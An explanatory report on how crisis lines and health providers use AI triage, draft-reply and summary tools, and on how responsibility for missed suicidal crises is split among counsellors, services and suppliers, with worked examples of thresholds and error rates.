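# Who answers for a missed crisis when AI and human counsellors share the work

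## What does the AI do in crisis work, and what do humans still decide?

People in acute distress can phone, text or message a crisis line online, usually for free and at any hour. The person who replies is trained to listen, ask about suicide and help someone plan the next few hours. Over the last decade, some crisis lines, clinics and other health providers have added software that ranks incoming messages by urgency, drafts replies, writes up conversations or flags people who may be in danger. Humans still decide what to say and whether to send help.

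Sometimes the AI and the counsellor both miss that a person is at serious risk. The counsellor, the service and the supplier could then each bear some responsibility. The counsellor is the trained person, paid or volunteer, licensed or not, who talks with someone in crisis. The service is the crisis line, clinic or health provider that organises the counsellors and chooses the software. The supplier is the company or group that builds the software.

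Demand explains much of the interest in these tools. The main US line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. By March 2026 it had received more than 23 million calls, texts and chats under that number, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Volume was then 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* that volume grew by 23% in fiscal year 2025, the twelve months to September.

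Texts have grown faster than calls or chats. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports 33,279 texts in July 2022 and 119,747 in September 2025, when there were also 460,264 calls and 92,936 chats. Over those three years, the monthly average time to answer stayed between 31 and 39 seconds for calls but ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. Officials told GAO that text conversations last longer and that fewer local staff are available for them. Some counsellors handle more than one text conversation at a time.

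### One conversation, from first message to closed record

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that people reach by text message, WhatsApp or web chat, has published its procedure. When someone texts its short number, an automated message asks what the crisis is. An algorithm then sorts the people waiting by estimated risk. Those who indicate a high risk of suicide reach a counsellor in under a minute on average, and the line aims to connect everyone with one in under five minutes.

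The sorting algorithm is a triage tool, software that ranks or flags messages or people by estimated risk so that humans see some before others. Somebody decides beforehand how the ranking should work, and no counsellor makes a decision when the tool applies it. Crisis lines can also operate without a triage tool. GAO describes 988 as routing each text by the phone's area code to a portal where any available counsellor in that state can pick it up. If nobody answers within five minutes, the text moves to a national backup centre.

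The counsellor then writes back, beginning a conversation of perhaps 15 to 45 minutes. The counsellor may use a draft tool, which is software that proposes replies to send, edit or discard. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied one on a WhatsApp crisis line in India, which began using it in March 2025 and gave it to more than 200 counsellors. The counsellor can ask for a draft at any point in the chat. It appears in a separate panel, and nothing reaches the client until a human sends it. The paper presents this arrangement as ensuring that judgement and responsibility "remained with the human counselor". But the design only determines who sends a message. It leaves open whether that person bears all the responsibility for a bad one, which is the question behind most disputes in this field.

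The counsellor asks directly about suicide early in the conversation. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed order of questions on Crisis Text Line: whether the person has suicidal thoughts, has a plan, has access to the means, and expects to act within 48 hours. *Crisis counseling via text* (2021), an article in Counseling Today, a magazine for professional counsellors, gives sample wording in which the counsellor thanks the texter for describing their stress, explains that the aim is to make sure they are safe, and asks, "Do you have thoughts about ending your life?" Adding that everyone gets this question helps the texter not to feel singled out.

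Software could assist at this stage too, by triaging during the conversation instead of before it. Low and colleagues trained a model on stored conversations to estimate from the opening part of a chat whether it would end with a call to the emergency services. They suggest such a model might alert a supervisor sooner or offer the counsellor a second opinion.

If the answers suggest high risk, the counsellor brings in a supervisor. They first try to agree on a safety plan with the texter, a set of steps the texter will take to get through the danger, such as contacting someone they trust or moving away from the means they had in mind. If the texter cannot or will not agree to stay safe, the supervisor decides whether to involve the emergency services. Crisis Text Line says this happens in under 1% of its conversations. The line cannot locate a phone, so the supervisor gives the number and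 carrier to a local 911 centre, whose staff locate the phone and decide whom to send.

The counsellor could not make that decision alone. According to Counseling Today, counsellors on the line do not know a texter's name, number or location unless the texter offers them. So the counsellor, who has followed every message, lacks the information needed to send help. The supervisor who can send it is watching many conversations and relies at least partly on the counsellor to raise the alarm. Two people can therefore share responsibility for a failure to act, even when no AI is involved.

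As soon as a conversation ends, Crisis Text Line counsellors label the issues that came up. *SAGE* (2026), a study of AI-generated counselling replies, used chats from a volunteer-run national service whose volunteers afterwards choose from 29 categories of distress and rate from 1 to 5 how much relief the person seemed to get. Low and colleagues treated the counsellors' labels as the correct answers when training and scoring models for recognising mental health issues. A counsellor who overlooks a sign of danger in the chat will probably leave it out of the label too, and a model trained on such labels can learn to miss the same sign.

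A summary tool takes over part of this writing by producing the record of a conversation for the counsellor, a supervisor or the next clinician. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) tested a system for email counselling in Germany that condenses each message into a few bullet points. Each point links to the passage it came from, and the counsellor can edit the text. In the trial, 34 professional counsellors wrote to students who played clients, so it is evidence of how such a tool works but not of how it performs in a real emergency. Two of the system's seven functions offered hypotheses about the client's relationships and suggestions for the counsellor's next step. Counsellors opened those two panels more often than any other, so software that a service buys to save on paperwork can also shape the counselling.

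The record matters far more in a clinic than on an anonymous text line, because the colleague who sees the patient next may have little other information. On a text line there may be no next clinician, and the handover is a list of places to seek further help. Counsellors at 988's local centres know those places best, and GAO heard that counsellors at the national backup centres have limited information about them. Local centres answered about 43% of 988's texts in September 2025.

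### Prediction without a conversation

Health providers also use triage tools without waiting for anyone to ask for help. The software uses diagnoses, past admissions, prescriptions and other patient records to estimate who is most likely to attempt suicide over the coming months. A clinician then decides whether a high score warrants a phone call, an earlier appointment or no change.

With this kind of prediction, a patient with a low score may hear from nobody, whereas a texter ranked low in a queue still reaches a counsellor, only later. The score can also influence a conversation that does take place. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) worry that a clinician may discount a patient's report of worsening suicidal thoughts because the software has rated the risk as low. They describe this as a danger inherent in psychiatry,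 where the patient's own account is often the main evidence, but do not measure how often it happens.

### Missed crises, false alarms and the threshold

A triage tool usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. A missed crisis occurs when the tool, the human or both treat a person at serious risk as not at risk. A false alarm occurs when a person or message is flagged as high risk but isn't.

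With any given tool, fewer missed crises generally means more false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 people text a line one night and 50 of them are at serious risk. With a high threshold, the tool flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly, so it raises 10 false alarms and misses 20 crises. When the service lowers the threshold, the tool flags 200 people, including 45 of the 50 at serious risk. It now misses only 5 crises but raises 155 false alarms, and the 45 people who most need a quick answer share the front of the queue with 155 others.

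The harm done by a missed crisis or a false alarm depends on when it happens. If the tool misses someone in the queue, the counsellor can still catch the danger a few minutes later by asking the usual questions. There are fewer chances to catch a crisis missed later in the process. A false alarm in the queue makes someone else wait a few more minutes, but a supervisor's false alarm can bring police to the door of a person who was in no immediate danger.

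### How widely services use these tools

Nobody has a reliable count of how much crisis lines use AI. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) call the extent of use "unknown" in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, which sets out a plan for a scoping review, a systematic map of the existing research on a subject. They registered the plan in March 2026, found 3,380 separate records to screen, and expect results by winter 2027. The review will leave out papers on law, ethics and governance unless they report original research, so it will probably cover what researchers have tried more fully than who is responsible when something goes wrong.

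A count of official systems would miss some of the AI use in crisis work. For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line and found that some used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or look up how to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One pasted in excerpts from real conversations and asked for suggestions. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line, states that machine learning plays no part in its support, but a policy cannot guarantee that no volunteer has a chatbot open in another browser tab. When a counsellor uses a tool that the service did not choose and the maker did not supply for crisis work, the usual division into counsellor, service and supplier becomes less clear.

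### Who the humans are

Crawford and colleagues describe crisis counsellors who range from university students to trained therapists, some paid and some not. Crisis Text Line's counsellors are volunteers who pass a background check, complete a training programme and commit to four hours a week until they reach 200 hours. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Crisis Text Line tells texters that a volunteer is not a medical professional and cannot give medical advice. The volunteers' supervisors are paid staff with a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience of crisis work. The Indian line has both volunteers and full-time counsellors, and 82% of those who answered the survey by Pham and colleagues had a postgraduate degree in psychology.

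These differences affect what can fairly be expected of a counsellor. A licensed clinician must follow professional rules and can lose their licence for breaking them. An unlicensed volunteer relies on the service's training and the instructions on the screen. If both encourage trust in the software, it seems harsh to expect the volunteer to distrust it. More of the responsibility then falls on the supervisor and the service that designed the training.

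Even the service responsible can be hard to identify. The federal government oversees 988, but a nonprofit administers the shared system, and states, local governments or private bodies run its more than 200 independent centres. By contrast, GAO notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line itself and employs the people who answer it. A caller could reach a government employee on one line and an unpaid charity volunteer on another.

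### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably, which causes confusion in this subject. Responsibility means the duties a person or body has and their part in causing what happened. Accountability means the arrangements by which someone must explain, document and answer for those duties. Liability means the legal consequences of harm, such as damages. Madeira and colleagues show how unclear liability can be. If a model underestimates an imminent danger of suicide, the liable party may be the clinician who relied on it, the institution that brought it in or the developer that trained it on poor data.

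Suppose a patient tells a clinic's counsellor one evening that he has a plan to end his life. The clinic's summary tool leaves the plan out of the record. The counsellor, with four more records to finish, approves it without rereading the conversation. The next morning a second clinician reads the record, sees nothing urgent and sends him home, and the patient comes to serious harm.

The counsellor is responsible because they had a duty to check the record, and the supplier is responsible because its software made the omission. Accountability rests mainly with the clinic, which holds the conversation and the record and from which the family or an inspector will demand an explanation. The clinic alone might be liable, if a court makes it pay for its employee's carelessness. If the second clinician instead happens to ask the patient about suicide, hears of the plan and keeps him safe, the counsellor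 and the supplier have still failed in the same way, and the clinic still ought to find out why. But with no injury, there may be nothing for a court to compensate.

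## Who decides how many crises a triage tool may miss?

Whoever sets a triage tool's threshold decides roughly what share of crises the tool will miss, before any counsellor has seen a message. The US telehealth company Cerebral gave an unusually full account of how it chose its threshold.

Cerebral's patients could message their care team about anything from a change of appointment to a suicidal crisis, and an urgent message could wait behind many routine ones. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector-1, which the company ran in October 2022 to find the urgent messages. The tool looked for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. Cerebral helped to build it and employed the people who used it.

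A filter first checked each message against a list of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". If a message contained none of them, the tool classified it as not a crisis. The remaining messages went to a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. When the probability exceeded the threshold, the software posted the message to a Slack channel, where a crisis specialist read it and decided what to do. Other staff still read the unflagged messages as usual.

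### Twenty false alarms for one missed crisis

To choose a threshold, the developers had to say how much worse a missed crisis was than a false alarm. They added up the tool's mistakes like this:

cost = (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms) + (cost of a missed crisis × number of missed crises)

Cost here means harm or wasted effort, not money. The published formula also has a third term, which the paper doesn't define.

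The developers then surveyed six of Cerebral's clinicians, business leaders and data scientists. They asked how many false alarms each would be willing to review by hand to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. The paper lists no patients among the six, although patients bear the harm of a missed crisis. The question also covered only the work false alarms create for staff, and left out unwelcome calls to patients who were in no danger.

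The ratio sets a threshold for flagging. If a message has probability p of being a crisis, the expected loss is 20 × p if it is left unflagged and 1 × (1 − p) if it is flagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(1 + 20), about 0.048. On that reasoning, a specialist should see any message with at least a 5% chance of being a crisis.

Yet Cerebral ran the tool with a threshold of 0.01. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, that would have implied that a missed crisis was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Swaminathan and colleagues report both this threshold and the ratio that six people agreed on, without explaining the mismatch. They found the threshold by searching for the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alarms. The model's probabilities were inaccurate, partly because about a third of its training messages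 were crises, compared with about one in 200 in real use, and that may be why the threshold came out so low. It was more cautious than the agreed ratio implied, but it is hard to say who chose it, because the six people agreed on the ratio and the threshold was then calculated from imperfect data.

### What the threshold did in October 2022

Cerebral's patients sent 102,471 messages that month. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the tool flagged 97.5% of the crises, and 66% of its flags were correct. On the worst day, it flagged 89% of the crises. The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with a flag within a minute.

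Before the tool was introduced, the average response time was over 9 hours, according to an internal analysis. The comparison is rough because that figure is an average for chat messages in general, while the figure for flagged messages is a median. Even so, patients whose messages the tool flagged almost certainly heard from someone much sooner than they would have without it.

If the published rates are right, 550 of every 100,000 messages are crises, and the tool flags 536 of them and misses about 14. If 66% of its flags are correct, it raises about 812 flags, of which about 276 are false alarms. When a missed crisis counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the misses have a total weight of 280 and the false alarms 276, so the two kinds of mistake count about equally. Someone who thought a missed crisis was 100 times as bad would assign five-sixths of the total weight to the misses,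 and would want a lower threshold.

The paper also gives a specificity of 0.97, meaning the tool did not flag 97% of the messages that were not crises. This figure covers only the 9,795 messages that got past the filter. In the example above, a manager who applied it to the whole stream would expect nearly 3,000 false alarms, more than ten times the correct number.

The miss rate depends on the mix of messages as well as the threshold. In an earlier test on 481 stored messages, the same threshold of 0.01 caught 99% of crises but flagged 88% of the messages that were not crises. The developers had taken many of those messages from the week before a patient's known crisis, when even a non-crisis message could sound like a crisis. A service that buys a triage tool therefore can't assume that the supplier's test results will hold for its own messages.

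### The misses nobody counted

Swaminathan and colleagues give the number of messages as 102,471 in some passages and 120,471 in others. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals the number that passed the filter plus the number that did not.

The other disagreement, over how many crises the filter stopped, matters more. A summary of the messages lists 28, but the review of the tool's errors found only 4. The statistical model missed another 13. If the filter stopped 4 crises, the whole system caught about 97%. If it stopped 28, the system caught about 93%, and the miss rate more than doubles.

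Both counts include only the misses that somebody noticed. Specialists labelled every flagged message as correct or incorrect, but no one went back through the roughly 100,000 unflagged ones. Instead, Cerebral's policy required other staff to report any missed crisis they spotted to the crisis team, and a specialist then entered it in a spreadsheet. The researchers assumed that no other unflagged message was a crisis. This assumption saved them from reading all the unflagged messages, and they expected the policy to make it reliable.

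But if the tool and the staff both missed a crisis, the study counted it as a success. The reported sensitivity is therefore closer to an upper limit. If both had missed another 50 crises in the example of 100,000 messages, the tool's true sensitivity would be 89%. Staff who trust a tool may also read unflagged messages less carefully, which would make such misses more common and harder to find. Cerebral could have checked a random sample of unflagged messages, but it would have needed a large one, because 50 unnoticed crises would be only about 1 in 2,000 of those messages.

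### Could anyone have seen the misses coming?

The review of errors quotes phrases from the messages that the filter stopped, including "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Neither is slang or code, and a clinician asked how people express suicidal thoughts might well have suggested both.

A fixed word list is certain to miss some messages, although nobody can predict their exact wording. Swaminathan and colleagues name these misses as a limitation of their design, and they reviewed them to find phrases to add. After that review, Cerebral knew about those particular gaps, so a later miss caused by the same phrases would be harder to excuse. That could matter for the service's legal duties as well as its moral ones.

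Word lists also go out of date. In *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) studied 703,975 conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people. Volunteers had been recording the topic of each conversation using a set of 19 labels. The researchers argue that young people's language for distress changes too quickly for any fixed set, and they expanded the labels to 39. In a test of finding conversations about bullying, an analyst searching by keyword reached 25% accuracy, while a method based on short descriptions written by a language model reached 70%. Both methods sort conversations by topic after they end, so these figures are not miss rates for triage, but they do give a service good reason to expect that a list it never updates will perform worse each year.

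### Crisis Text Line's figures

Crisis Text Line also began with a word list. According to its July 2017 post *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, staff chose 50 words in 2013, mostly by instinct, and a conversation went to the top of the queue if one of them appeared in the texter's first few messages. A texter who wrote that they were *not* suicidal could therefore jump ahead of everyone, while someone already on their way to end their life could be passed over because they had used none of the words.

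The organisation replaced the list with a machine learning model, which learned which words and phrases in opening messages tended to precede a high-risk rating from the counsellor at the end of the conversation. Nancy Lublin, the founder and then chief executive, said in an interview for the Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* that texters who mentioned being in the military were twice as likely to need an emergency call as those who wrote that they wanted to kill themselves.

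On more than 45,000 new conversations, the new model was 90.2% accurate, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list. But if 1 texter in 20 is at imminent risk, a tool that flags nobody is 95% accurate. The post also doesn't give the word list's miss rate, so a 13% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 40% to 35%.

The new model halved the false alarms but cut the misses by only about an eighth, and that balance also reflects a choice. Crisis Text Line could probably have missed fewer crises by setting a lower threshold and accepting more false alarms. There may have been good reasons not to, but the post doesn't discuss the decision.

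A later post, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, reports that a set of neural networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and so missed about one in seven. The tool read only the opening messages, so counsellors still had a chance to catch the rest. In 2022, after news reports that it had shared data with a for-profit company, Crisis Text Line defended its use of data in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. The statement again described the triage algorithm as 86% effective, although the organisation's store of messages had grown from 65 million to more than 200 million.

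Crisis Text Line's recent descriptions of its triage are less specific. An article in Interconnected, published after the US service had passed 11 million conversations, confirms that AI still sorts the queue. In August, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it would help the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, write standards for how AI products respond to young people at risk of suicide. Neither document includes an error rate for Crisis Text Line's own triage.

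At this scale, even a small miss rate affects many people. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports more than 1.5 million contacts in 2025. If 1% of them came from people at imminent risk and the tool missed 14% of those, about 2,100 people in immediate danger would have waited in the queue without priority.

### Who waits instead

Lublin compared the system to a hospital emergency room, where a patient with a heart attack goes straight in and a child with a sprained ankle may wait an hour. Few people would object to that, but a nurse there can look at the ankle, while a triage tool has to rank people from a few short messages.

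Suppose six people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every two minutes. If they are seen in order of arrival, the last person waits 12 minutes. If the tool moves her to the front, she waits 2 minutes and each of the other five waits 2 minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same, because the tool has changed the order without making any counsellor available sooner.

If the tool is right about all six, this is a good trade. But if the tool missed a crisis among the other five, that person waits longer than they would have without it. Each false alarm that joins the queue later and is moved ahead of them adds another 2 minutes. So a service that adopts triage can't defend a miss by saying the person would have had to wait anyway.

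*When AI Listens First* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a helpline where callers speak to an AI system first and some then go on to a human counsellor. The model accounts for waiting times and for callers who hang up. In the model, a more accurate triage system doesn't necessarily improve results. This could happen if a better system finds more people who need a counsellor, the queue for counsellors grows, and some of those people give up before anyone answers. The model also suggests that the AI should usually focus entirely on either triage or emotional support, depending on which works better.

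These results are theoretical and depend on assumptions about how long people will wait. A helpline can test such assumptions against its own records. *A call center model for online mental health support* (2022) simulated a queue with triage for the Dutch line 113 Suicide Prevention, including the time counsellors need to recover between conversations, and accurately reproduced the line's real waiting times. Before changing a threshold, a service could use a similar simulation to estimate how much longer unflagged people would wait. A service that skips this estimate is still choosing to make those people wait longer, but doesn't know how much longer.

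### Thresholds that nobody chose

Even with better software, someone must choose how many crises a triage tool may miss. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, compared two models on conversations from SafeUT, a crisis service in the western United States. When shown one higher-risk and one lower-risk conversation, the neural network gave the higher-risk one the higher score about 90% of the time, and a simpler model did so about 88% of the time. The network missed 38% of the higher-risk conversations and the simpler model missed 60%, but the network had a false alarm rate of 7%, compared with 2% for the simpler model. Because the two ranked conversations almost equally well, most of the difference in misses came from the score each required to flag a conversation as higher-risk.

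Four reviewers then reread the 32 conversations that the network had missed. They judged 15 of them to be lower risk than the counsellor had recorded. A miss rate is only as reliable as the human judgements that researchers treat as the truth, and trained people often disagree on those judgements.

The supplier of a general-purpose chatbot may set the threshold without meaning to. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency and asked each chatbot how soon the person should be seen. In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), the chatbots recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of at once. In 97% of all 786 mistakes, they recommended more urgent care than the case needed.

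The chatbots put the cases in much the same order of urgency but differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the chatbots' caution comes from the training data or from safety training. If so, a service that builds a triage tool on one of these models inherits a threshold from an AI company that may never have considered the service's queue. The study used complete, artificial messages and models released by March 2026, so its error rates may not apply to real crisis conversations or to newer models. The point about thresholds probably applies more widely, because any system that sorts people into levels needs them.

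Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, which used transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. Their best model worked from English translations and found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test. An Arabic-focused model that worked from the original transcripts found 12, up from none before the researchers trained it on the helpline's calls. The four-call difference between the two models is too small to settle which approach is better.

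Each model answered yes or no, so the threshold was "whatever the model itself applies". The researchers could also read the probability that the model assigned to "yes", and a service with access to that number could set its own threshold. A supplier that provides only the yes or no makes that choice for the service. When a model's answer was unreadable, Ma and colleagues counted it as a no. In a test this affects only the score, but in live use it would treat a software fault as a sign that the caller was safe.

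Small changes in what a triage tool reads can also change which cases it flags. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, had a language model assess 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German service for young people, and found that the style of the instructions shifted the balance between catching risk and raising false alarms. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers described the same suicidal patient to a consumer chatbot with and without normal medical findings. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared in all 16 responses without the findings and in none of the 16 with them, although the danger was the same. ChatGPT Health is not a crisis line's triage tool, but a supplier's update or a rewritten prompt could change such a tool's behaviour in a similarly unexpected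 way.

Most of this research uses stored conversations. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a review, warns that such studies often rely on broad or unstable labels and do not prove that a model is ready for real-time decisions.

### Different miss rates for different people

One threshold can produce very different miss rates for different groups. Suppose a tool misses 5% of crises among most texters but 15% among speakers of a minority dialect, who account for a tenth of all crises. The overall miss rate is 6%, which looks acceptable, and the service may never learn that the tool misses crises in one group three times as often.

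There is little evidence on how often this happens in crisis triage. In a 2022 statement, Crisis Text Line said its data helps texters get equitable service across demographics, but it gave no error rates by group. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data. Thomas and colleagues included only female users, partly because they made up more than 85% of the line's contacts, so the results can't show how well the model would assess boys.

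The nearest evidence comes from software that detects emotions in text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested several such models on African American Vernacular English. One model's rate of detecting an emotion that was not there rose from 25% in texts with few features of the dialect to 60% in texts with many. A model based on GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often in the dialect as in general American English. These results don't measure detection of suicide risk, and they can't be used to predict which way a crisis line's own tool would err. But they show that software can classify the same feelings differently depending on who expresses them, which is enough reason for a crisis line to check its tool for such differences.

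A single service will find it difficult to check how many crises its tool misses. Swaminathan and colleagues reported separate results for patients aged 18 to 21, partly because younger people may use different slang. The tool caught 97.6% of their crisis messages, almost the same as for all patients. But that group sent only about 40 crisis messages in the month, and the confidence interval ran from 87% to nearly 100%, so the tool could have been missing about one in eight. A small crisis line would need years to gather enough cases for a useful estimate. A supplier with many customers could get one much sooner by pooling their results, if the services recorded their misses and agreed to share them.

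## How well do counsellors catch the AI's mistakes?

People often defend an imperfect tool by pointing out that a person reads its output before anything happens. The strength of this defence depends on how often that person notices a mistake. Suppose a summary tool leaves suicidal thoughts out of 20 records in every 1,000. A counsellor who catches 90% of these omissions misses 2, and one who catches 30% misses 14. A service that only checks whether a review took place would rate them equally, because both reviewed every record. The tool and the counsellor may also fail on the same people, because a tired counsellor can easily miss a hint vague enough for software to drop.

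### What counsellors in India did with the drafts

The WhatsApp crisis line in India offers some of the best evidence from live crisis work. Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors, observed counsellors at work in 8 sessions, and received 56 survey responses. They also collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the draft tool in its first seven months.

The paper compared the drafts with the final messages and found substantial edits in 27,778 cases, or 29.5%. The other 70.5% includes both drafts that counsellors sent almost unchanged and drafts they rejected outright, and the paper doesn't give separate numbers. If counsellors rejected 20,000 drafts, 63% of the remaining drafts went out almost unchanged. If they rejected 50,000, the figure is 37%.

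People who review an AI's drafts can reject most of them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients. That system drafted a reply to every message, wanted or not. The Indian counsellors had to ask for a draft, so they probably rejected a smaller share.

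A counsellor may read a good draft carefully and send it without edits, so an unedited draft isn't necessarily unchecked. The researchers measured edits with BLEU, a score of how closely the wording of two texts matches, and treated anything above 0.9 as essentially unchanged. On the usual version of that score, replacing one word in the middle of a 40-word draft gives about 0.93. A counsellor who fixed a serious mistake by changing one word could therefore be grouped with counsellors who never checked the draft.

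The substantial edits mostly concerned style. Counsellors removed a question in 55% of the edited messages, cut an expression of empathy in 33% and reworded a question in 26%. In interviews, they talked about adjusting the tone and letting the client lead. A language model sorted the edits into categories, none of which was "corrected a mistake". So the 27,778 edits show that many counsellors worked on the drafts, but not how often they caught a draft that overlooked a danger. It would be especially useful to know which questions they removed, because a frightened person may find it easier to talk without a third question in a row, but removing a question about suicide could lead the counsellor to miss a crisis.

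Counsellors disagreed about the tool's value in the most dangerous cases. In the survey, 68% agreed that it helped them keep clients physically safe. But in open-ended answers, 11 of the 56 said it helped most with suicide or self-injury, while 8 said it helped least with those cases.

Newer counsellors were less likely to agree that the tool helped with safety. Nine of the 20 with less than six months' experience agreed, compared with 29 of the 36 who had been there longer. One newcomer, who talks with one client at a time, said that in high-risk cases they could write a better reply themselves while waiting for the tool's. A counsellor with over three years' experience, who often handles up to three clients at once, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks. The difference may therefore have as much to do with workload as with experience.

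Of the 20 counsellors interviewed, 14 also described the tool picking up something they had missed. A service that removed a draft tool because counsellors check its output badly would lose this second check.

Pham and colleagues did not measure what happened to clients. They mention earlier work at the same crisis line in which counsellors using the tool scored higher on 23 measures of counselling quality. That is encouraging, but counsellors could score higher on those measures without missing fewer crises.

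### Summaries finished in half a minute

Counsellors check an AI-written summary at the end of a conversation, when they may be tired and someone else may be waiting. The nonprofit Tech Matters makes Aselo, open-source software that helplines use to manage calls and messages. It added a button that produces an editable three-paragraph summary.

In a trial of this feature, counsellors edited some of the summaries but often used them largely unchanged, according to Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*. With the summaries, wrap-up (entering data after a conversation) took under 30 seconds for slightly more chats and 2 to 60 minutes for slightly fewer.

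Tech Matters presents this as a success, and it does reduce paperwork. But three paragraphs of 50 words each take nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, and some helpline conversations last for hours. A counsellor who finishes the whole wrap-up in under 30 seconds has probably not compared the summary with the conversation. Some of those chats were probably very short, though, and a counsellor who has just finished a conversation remembers it far better than anyone who reads the record later.

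The accuracy figures come from the counsellors themselves, who rated about 60% of the summaries and called 81% of those "very accurate", or roughly half of all the summaries. A counsellor will still rate a summary as accurate if they skim it and overlook an omission, or if they never noticed the veiled reference to suicide in the chat. When counsellors marked a summary as inaccurate, it was usually because the conversation had been too brief to fill three paragraphs. To find out how often the summaries omit risk information, someone else would have to compare a sample of them with the conversations.

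### What AI notes leave out

Ontario ran a small test of this kind when its procurement agency was choosing suppliers of AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. The agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes.

Tools from 17 of the 20 suppliers that the agency approved missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two tests, and six missed them in both, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine tools invented something, such as anxiety that nobody had discussed, and 12 recorded the wrong drug. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a supplier's score, and a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved.

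Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the auditor doesn't say whether the missing details included suicidal thoughts. The tools may also have improved since. Participants in a discussion published by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a much larger count from general medicine. Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences that clinicians had annotated and found that the AI had invented 1.47% and omitted 3.45%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three other audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. None of these counts separates omissions of suicide risk from less important omissions.

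Notes written by humans also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind in the larger collection. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, because a good short note leaves some facts out on purpose. But a crisis line that stopped using its summary tool would still have incomplete records.

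An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A counsellor who reads in a summary that the client has no plan to end their life may remember never asking about one, and delete the sentence. But if the summary doesn't mention a plan, the counsellor has to think of the question unprompted or go back through the conversation.

AI checkers, models that read a transcript and a note and flag problems, have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on 500 pairs of notes in which one note had a single planted mistake. Depending on their design, the checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the mistake was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. A service therefore can't rely on a second AI alone to find what the first one left out.

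The software found more of the omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of two versions flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that omissions are no harder for humans to catch than other errors. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate.

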